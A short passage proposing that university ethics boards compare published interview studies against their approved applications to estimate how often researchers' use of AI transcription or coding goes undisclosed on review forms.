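Journals could help boards find out how much AI use they miss. Suppose a university collects 200 articles from interview studies that its board reviewed, and 40 of them mention AI transcription or coding. Someone then looks up the 40 applications and finds that 15 never mentioned AI. The board's form missed at least those 15 studies, and probably more, since few authors disclose AI use. Even a minimum would help the board decide whether to reword its question. A research assistant might finish the work in a week or two, without taking up the board volunteers' time.
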